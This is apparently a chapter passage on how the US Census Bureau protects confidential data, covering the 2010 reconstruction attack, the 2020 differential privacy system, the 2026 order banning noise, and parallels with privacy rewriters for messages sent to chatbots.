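Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that lets a reader identify the data a particular person supplied. From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau protected census data mainly by swapping, which Desfontaines describes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* as exchanging attributes between records at random. The Bureau kept the swapping rate secret, so users of the tables could not work out how much swapping had distorted them.

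For 2020 the Bureau built a new system, called TopDown, which works in three steps:

1. It counts people by characteristics such as race and voting age, at every level from the nation down to the census block, the smallest area.
2. It adds random noise to the counts. The noise can be positive or negative and averages zero.
3. It adjusts the noisy counts until none is negative, all are whole numbers, and the figures for small areas add up to the figures for the larger areas that contain them. This is the post-processing step.

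The state totals that determine seats in Congress contain no noise, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* points out. They are exact by design, so the privacy guarantee does not cover them.

The Bureau published its code and its privacy budget. For the tables used in redistricting, the total ε was 19.61, of which 17.14 covered data about people and 2.47 covered housing. That total is far smaller than the 667 calculated earlier for a 100-token paraphrase, and it covers everything one person contributed to those tables. But e^17.14 is about 28 million, so the worst-case guarantee is very weak. Desfontaines, who supports the system, says the Bureau chose its settings to make the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, not because they gave "rock-solid provable guarantees".

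Publishing the method does not help an attacker much. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising the researcher danah boyd, explains that the Bureau can reveal the range of the noise because outsiders still don't know how much it added to any one figure. Statisticians can use that range to calculate a margin of error, which the secrecy around swapping had made impossible.

### The attack on the 2010 tables

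The Bureau stopped using swapping after its own staff ran a reconstruction attack on the 2010 census, working backwards from published totals to individual records.

Suppose a block has three residents. One table lists a man of 61 and women of 30 and 34. Another lists an Asian man and two White women. Neither table describes an individual, but together they show that the 61-year-old man is Asian. Someone with a commercial database of names, addresses, ages and sexes can then find his name.

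The Bureau's staff did this for the whole country. Their software searched for a set of individual records that would produce the published tables, and gave each of 308.7 million people a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, reported the results in a 2021 court declaration:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed records that exactly matched a confidential record | 46% |
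| The same, allowing an error of one year in age | 71% |
| People matched to a name through commercial databases | 138 million |
| Those matches that proved correct | 52 million, or 17% of the population |
| Correct matches if the attacker had near-perfect names, addresses, ages and sexes | 179 million, or 58% |

Ruggles and Van Riper (2022), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the experiment had no control group. Many blocks have so many residents that an invented person of a random age and sex will often match somebody, which happened about 53 percent of the time in their simulation. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block was right about 78 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a match rate of 41 percent without any reconstruction, not far below the Bureau's 46 percent.

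Muralidhar (2022) raised a different problem in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*. Many sets of records can fit the same tables. If the second table in the example had listed an Asian man, an Asian woman and a White woman, either woman could be the Asian one, and if software gave only one answer, its choice would be arbitrary. Muralidhar argued that the Bureau had tested one reconstruction out of a practically unlimited number, and that another would attach different identities to the same records.

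Both objections were good, and the Bureau's early announcements had not addressed them. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) addressed them in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*. They grouped ages into the 38 ranges that the block tables use and found that only one set of records could fit the tables for 70 percent of blocks, which had 97 million residents. An attacker can verify this uniqueness from the published tables alone, and so knows which reconstructions to trust.

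To account for chance, the researchers looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common on their block, so the obvious guess would be wrong. In the fully solved blocks, 3.4 million such residents were also the only person on their block of their sex and age range. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95 percent accuracy, which was far more accurate than guessing from the block's make-up.

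That settles the narrower dispute in the Bureau's favour, at least for those blocks. The figures of 17 and 58 percent are still poor measures of harm, because they include a great many people whose race anyone could have guessed from the neighbourhood. The 3.4 million are about 1 percent of the population, and the attacker learns the race and ethnicity of someone whose name, address, age and sex they already had.

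Slow Boring's *Privacy concerns are breaking the Census* notes that private companies already study people's purchases to work out who is pregnant, and argues that "minimal privacy gains" are not worth less useful census data. That is a reasonable view about how much harm to tolerate, but the law doesn't exempt facts that a company could buy elsewhere, and people who stand out on their own street may have the most reason to care.

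### When is a good guess a disclosure?

The dispute about match rates rests on a philosophical disagreement about what counts as disclosure. Suppose a table shows that 95 of a block's 100 residents are White. A reader who guesses that any given resident is White will be right 95 percent of the time. Has the Bureau disclosed anyone's race?

Defenders of DP say no, and their test is whether removing a person's form would change the reader's guess about them. Without one White resident's form, the table shows 94 White people out of 99, or 94.9 percent. The reader's guess about that resident is practically the same, so the resident's answer can't be what revealed their race. Dwork and Roth's textbook gives the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may raise a smoker's premium because of the study, but it could have done so even if that smoker had never taken part.

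Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) pressed on this in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*. They predicted individual voters' race from surnames and census tables, using Bayes' rule:

odds of group B = (odds of B on the block) × Pr(surname | B) / Pr(surname | not B)

If a fifth of a block's residents belong to group B, and a surname is nine times as common in that group as outside it, the odds that a resident with that surname belongs to the group are 1/4 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69 percent. Noise that changed the group's share from 20 to 22 percent would raise that probability only to 72 percent. Kenny and colleagues found that the 2020 system did not prevent accurate predictions of this kind, and counted this as a limit on the privacy it provided.

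In the 2021 article *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, DP researchers including Dwork and Desfontaines replied that the system was never meant to stop such predictions, because any census accurate enough to be useful allows them. It was meant to stop a reader from learning what a particular person wrote on the form. This distinction is also why the 3.4 million people matter so much to the Bureau's case. The neighbourhood pattern gives the wrong answer for them, so the right one must come from their own records.

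Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026) point out in *A refreshment stirred, not shaken* that all privacy protection is relative, because a publisher can limit only what its release adds to what a reader could derive from other sources. But this distinction may not matter to someone whom a landlord turns away because of an inferred trait, since the harm is the same wherever the inference came from. The draft European guidelines include a test for inference.

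The test that the census table passes gives a different result for text. In the earlier example, a model placed a commenter in Melbourne because the comment mentioned a "hook turn". It is general knowledge that drivers there make hook turns, and publishing that fact breaches nobody's privacy. But the model could not have inferred where the commenter lived without the comment, so under this test, guessing a trait from someone's own words is a disclosure.

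### What noise did to the people who use the data

An error of five people matters far more in a hamlet of 20 than in a city of a million. Penn State researchers looked at death rates among racial and ethnic minorities and found that differential privacy undercounted people in rural areas and overcounted them in cities, according to Route Fifty's *Researchers raise concerns with differential privacy use on census data* (2020). The Census Bureau had not yet settled the final version of the technique when they did this work.

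Noise that averages zero should not favour cities, so the bias most likely comes from the third step. If a block has no Asian residents and the noise is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the noisy count is either 2 or −2. The Bureau won't publish a negative count, so the system raises −2 to 0, and the average published count becomes 1. A hundred such blocks gain about 100 residents who don't exist. The block counts must still add up to the totals for larger areas, so the system subtracts the same number from counts elsewhere.

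Goroff made this argument at a National Academies workshop about the Bureau's trial data, and suggested giving researchers the unbiased figures, including negative numbers. The Bureau published the noisy counts in 2023, but most users would rather have tables that add up. *Consistency of Data Products* (2022), a report by the JASON group of scientific advisers, examined the inconsistencies that noise can introduce.

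Kenny and colleagues measured how the new system could affect voting districts by comparing the published 2010 data with a version the Bureau had produced in a trial of the system. The trial version systematically undercounted precincts that were mixed by race or party, and the effect on any given map was hard to predict. American courts expect congressional districts to have almost exactly equal populations, and Kenny and colleagues concluded that districts drawn from such data would probably break that rule as courts now interpret it.

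The Bureau then raised the total ε from 12.2 to 19.61 before it released the real data. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues were noticeably less critical than before in *Evaluating bias and noise induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's privacy protection methods* (2024). They found the finished tables about as accurate as swapping would have made them, with errors generally no larger than those that come from missing people or counting them twice, though errors could still be substantial in places with few residents. They also found that the counts were too noisy to use before post-processing, which removed a lot of error but also added bias.

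Alabama sued to block the system but later dropped the case, and states drew their maps from the noisy data. This doesn't prove that the noise was harmless. But the worst findings concern versions that the Bureau never used for the official results, and people who cite those findings against the final system should mention this.

### The order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, the Secretary of Commerce, who oversees the Bureau, settled the matter by decree. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. It ranks three kinds of protection:

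- Coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and ranges, is the preferred method for every product.
- Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.
- Noise is forbidden for every product.

The order applies to products released from then on, and leaves the legal duty of confidentiality in place.

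The order's supporters mainly cite accuracy. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, said in August that the order was a "fairly blunt statement" that the Bureau will publish more or less what it collects. Hart (2026) reports this from a public session with the Bureau's leaders in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, and also gives what seems the best argument for the order, that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them. If the real number is 13, "10 to 14 residents" is true and visibly a range, whereas a noisy "11" is false but looks like a real count.

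A Commerce spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics. NPR asked for examples and got no reply. Some supporters want the data to show whether individuals are citizens, which the confidentiality law is meant to prevent. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) quotes an explainer in which the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, complains that DP makes it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals".

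Dwork and the other computer scientists who signed the article expect less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. They show how coarsening can fail with a county that has two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. To avoid revealing any one firm's staff numbers, the Bureau publishes only combined figures. With invented numbers, the county might look like this:

| | Brewing | Bottling | Published total |
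|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| South Bend | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Published total | 65 | 42 | |

The North Bend brewery is publicly owned, so suppose anyone can look up that it has 40 employees. Subtracting 40 from 52 gives the bottling company's 12, and subtracting 40 from 65 gives the other brewery's 25. The last firm's count follows from either remaining total, so this one outside fact reveals every count the grouping hid.

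Rounding has a similar problem. Suppose the Bureau rounds every figure to the nearest 5, and a table shows four groups with 0 people each and a total of 10. A figure that rounds to 0 is at most 2, and a total that rounds to 10 is at least 8, so each group must have exactly 2 people.

The Bureau can respond by publishing less. It could give only the county's total of 107 workers, which is safer but of little use to someone deciding whether to open a third brewery. If it hides a single cell, readers can recover it by subtracting the other cells from the row total, so it has to hide others too. Noise avoids this problem because subtracting one noisy figure from another gives an even noisier one. In its guide to the order, the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026) warns that data about local communities may become less timely, less useful and less detailed.

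The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) says that even critics of the 2020 DP methods have "deep concerns" about the ban. Many of those critics were demographers who wanted more detail about small places, but the order's permitted methods protect small places by removing detail.

Abowd and colleagues had already tested some of the alternatives on census data in a 2023 study. Swapping heavily enough to match the 2020 system's accuracy did not stop reconstruction, and partial suppression that gave some protection destroyed the data needed for redistricting. According to the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, when planning for 2030 began, a working group listed ten candidate approaches, including suppression, rounding and synthetic data.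 By June 2026 the plans relied on noise, and Dwork says the Bureau intended to use DP again until the order ruled it out.

### What the Bureau may still do

The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, from August 2026, calls the order "a positive shift". It also says that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail available for small areas and groups, where the risks are highest. The Bureau reads "noise" broadly, so the ban covers not only DP but also synthetic data and swapping, the method that protected the census from 1990.

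The restriction doesn't cover every random method. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that the Bureau may still publish data from random subsamples and use probabilistic rounding, because these leave the underlying records intact. Under probabilistic rounding, a count of 7 might become 5 with probability 60 percent and 10 with probability 40 percent, which averages 7. Hart adds that this method is ruled out for the 2030 census. The reasoning for the exemption is odd, since the 2020 system also left the confidential records alone and changed only the published counts. A better defence would be that a reader who sees "5" knows the true count is between 1 and 9, whereas ordinary noise has no such firm limit.

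Bureau employees may also use noise in papers and conference talks that carry a disclaimer. The effects on official products vary a good deal:

| Product | What the order changes |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | New methods needed; trial data due in mid-2027 |
| American Community Survey (ACS), a large yearly survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| County Business Patterns | The Bureau is looking for a replacement for noise |
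| Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics, on jobs and workers | Noise continues until about a dozen states revise their data agreements |
| Most economic indicators | Little, because they already rely on suppression |

Dwork points out that the Bureau has used noise in one of its job statistics products, the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, since 2002.

The nearest precedent for redistricting data without noise is discouraging. According to Jarosz and colleagues, Bureau leaders said in August that the last such file dates from 1980. It had less detail on race, no count of people old enough to vote, and block-level figures only in some areas. Asked whether some mapmakers might find such data unusable, Abowd told NPR, "I'm pretty sure most would."

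People who attended the August session understood it differently. Hart heard that the Bureau would not discontinue any products. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), working from attendees' notes, reported that entire data sets would disappear. Both accounts may be right if a product can survive while losing many of its tables, but that would not help a county whose figures were lost.

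### The first releases under the ban

The first real test was the ACS. On 4 August the Bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 one-year estimates while it assessed the order's impact (Insights Association, *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data*, 2026). In a letter of 4 September, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order for the delay and asked the Commerce Secretary to help get the estimates released.

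The tables came out on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with small counts with those from the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that the Bureau had removed data. This is the best evidence so far against the gloomier forecasts, and critics of the order should take it seriously.

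It was also the easiest case, because the one-year estimates leave out the villages and small counties that critics worry about. They cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for some supplementary tables, according to a notice from the Census Bureau (2026). A check for missing tables also can't detect weaker privacy. If the Bureau removed noise and published the same detail, either it found another way to protect people, or the noise had given little protection, or the tables now reveal more. Only an attack on the new tables could show which of these is true.

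The five-year estimates, which do cover small places, will be a harder test. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward a release in January 2027. That isn't obviously a delay, because the previous edition was due on 29 January 2026 (Delaware Office of State Planning Coordination, 2025). Even this edition will provide little evidence about the ban, since four of its five years of data have the old protections. The first edition entirely without noise will be the one for 2029.

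The dispute has also spread to what the census should ask. Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports a proposal to leave noncitizens without green cards out of the 2030 count and to drop questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. Jarosz and colleagues say that leaked planning documents give the ban on noise as a reason for dropping those questions. *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) records a Harvard panel on 1 October at which Hardy pointed the audience to groups campaigning against changes to the census as the 13 October deadline for public comments approached. Dropping a question is the most complete form of suppression, because an answer that nobody collects can't leak, but it also removes the figures that civil-rights lawyers use to challenge unfair maps.

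### The same three methods in a message

*What Does "Coarsening" Look Like?* (Mather, 2026) applies six protection methods to one hypothetical census table so that readers can compare them. The methods can be compared nearly as well on a sentence. Suppose a tenant writes, "I live in Leeds and my landlord won't return my deposit. What can I do?"

| Method | In a census table | In the tenant's message | What the recipient can tell |
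|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsening | "10 to 14" instead of 13 | "I live in a city" | The detail is vague |
| Suppression | An empty cell | The place is missing, or a label such as [CITY] replaces it | A label shows that something is missing; silent deletion doesn't |
| Noise | 11 instead of 13 | "I live in Glasgow" | Nothing looks wrong |

The order's supporters have a stronger case here than they do with tables. If the rewriter changes the tenant's city from Leeds to Glasgow, the remote model will confidently explain the wrong law, because Scotland has its own rules on deposits. If the rewriter writes "a city" instead, the model can respond with a question about which country the city is in. The rewriter could also have written "a city in England", which hides Leeds among dozens of places and has almost no effect on the answer. Good coarsening keeps the distinctions that matter to the task,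 and a rewriter that can interpret the question can often identify them.

Noise in census counts largely averages out across a thousand blocks. Noise in the tenant's address would not, because the tenant has only one address to give and place names such as Leeds, Glasgow and Cardiff can't be averaged.

But coarsening has the same weakness in paraphrased text as in census tables. "A city in England", "a university hospital" and "a team that has just been promoted" are harmless separately but may leave only one candidate when combined, much as the row and column totals left one possible number of bottling workers. The linkage attacks described earlier work this way. A census office can at least check a planned table against everything it has already published, but a person who writes to several chatbots over several years has no list of what they have already disclosed.

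### Telling readers about the distortion

The Bureau kept secret the rate at which it swapped records, but it published the method and budget for DP. Desfontaines thinks this openness is part of what made people angry, because the inaccuracies became "impossible to ignore". That seems somewhat unfair, since DP took most of the blame even though users had been working with altered data since 1990.

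A fluent paraphrase is closer to swapping. The recipient can't tell what has changed, and a researcher who downloads a dataset of rewritten messages may quote sentences that nobody wrote. Publishing the method would help, and it doesn't weaken differential privacy, because the guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the method. The prompt could include a note that places and dates may be false, and the remote model could then cover several possibilities or explain how the answer depends on them.

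Notes that mark where text was coarsened or suppressed can themselves reveal sensitive information. A label that replaces a diagnosis reveals that there was one. The census has the same problem on a smaller scale, since a cell left blank in a table of small counts suggests that somebody is in it.

### Who sets the budget

Bureau staff have long known that no formula determines how much protection is enough. Zeisset's *Suppression vs. Random Rounding*, prepared for the 1980 census, called the degree of protection "necessarily a matter of judgment". For 2020, a committee of senior Bureau officials made that judgment when it chose ε. Hart argues that this choice was a policy decision about acceptable risk, which the Bureau presented as a technical matter. Michael Hawes, the Bureau statistician who chaired the August session, agreed that finding the balance is "inherently a policy decision".

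That seems right about ε, and it gives elected governments a fair claim to set its value. It is a weaker defence of the order, which doesn't set a level of risk. At least three speakers at the session told the Bureau's leaders that ranking accuracy first is a policy choice, but forbidding a method is a technical choice that experts should make. A government that wanted more accurate tables could have ordered a larger ε. According to Cook, the legal standard of confidentiality has not changed, so the Bureau must meet it with fewer tools.

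Critics objected as much to how the decision was made as to its content. The order took effect at once, without public comment. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) says that overriding the agencies' technical expertise by order in this way is highly unusual and may be unprecedented. Brookings' *What’s the noise?* (2026) notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether the department had consulted enough experts or had enough technical evidence. The 2020 system went through years of trial releases, and outside researchers such as Kenny's team found faults in them while the Bureau could still adjust the settings. The Bureau plans trial data for 2030 too, but it can't choose noise if the alternatives turn out worse unless a later administration revokes the order. It also hasn't said what will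 replace ε as a running total of risk. Jarosz and colleagues report that it will assess products case by case, which is closer to the simulated-attacker approach to rewriting than to the approach that requires a bound.

Rewriters also contain policy decisions of this kind, usually in places where users won't look. GRASP's designers made privacy 90 percent of its reward. DP-Prompt's privacy depends on a temperature and a clipping range, and Anthropic chooses how many accounts a group needs before an analyst may read about it. People other than the writer chose these numbers, which determine how much usefulness is traded for protection.

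A census has to strike a single balance between privacy and accuracy for everyone, because one publisher holds hundreds of millions of records and issues one set of tables. Respondents bear the privacy risk, while inaccurate tables harm towns, researchers and voters, and neither group can decide for the other. Anyone in the world can read the tables, and nobody can withdraw them once they are published.

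The tenant's case differs from the Bureau's in nearly every respect. The tenant is one person sending one message to one provider, with no other records to hide it among, and would bear the harm from both exposure and bad advice. No common rule is needed, so the tenant can send "Leeds" when asking about a deposit and "a city" when asking for a poem about rain. A data holder that publishes thousands of people's rewritten messages is much more like the Bureau, except that its users can't object by voting.
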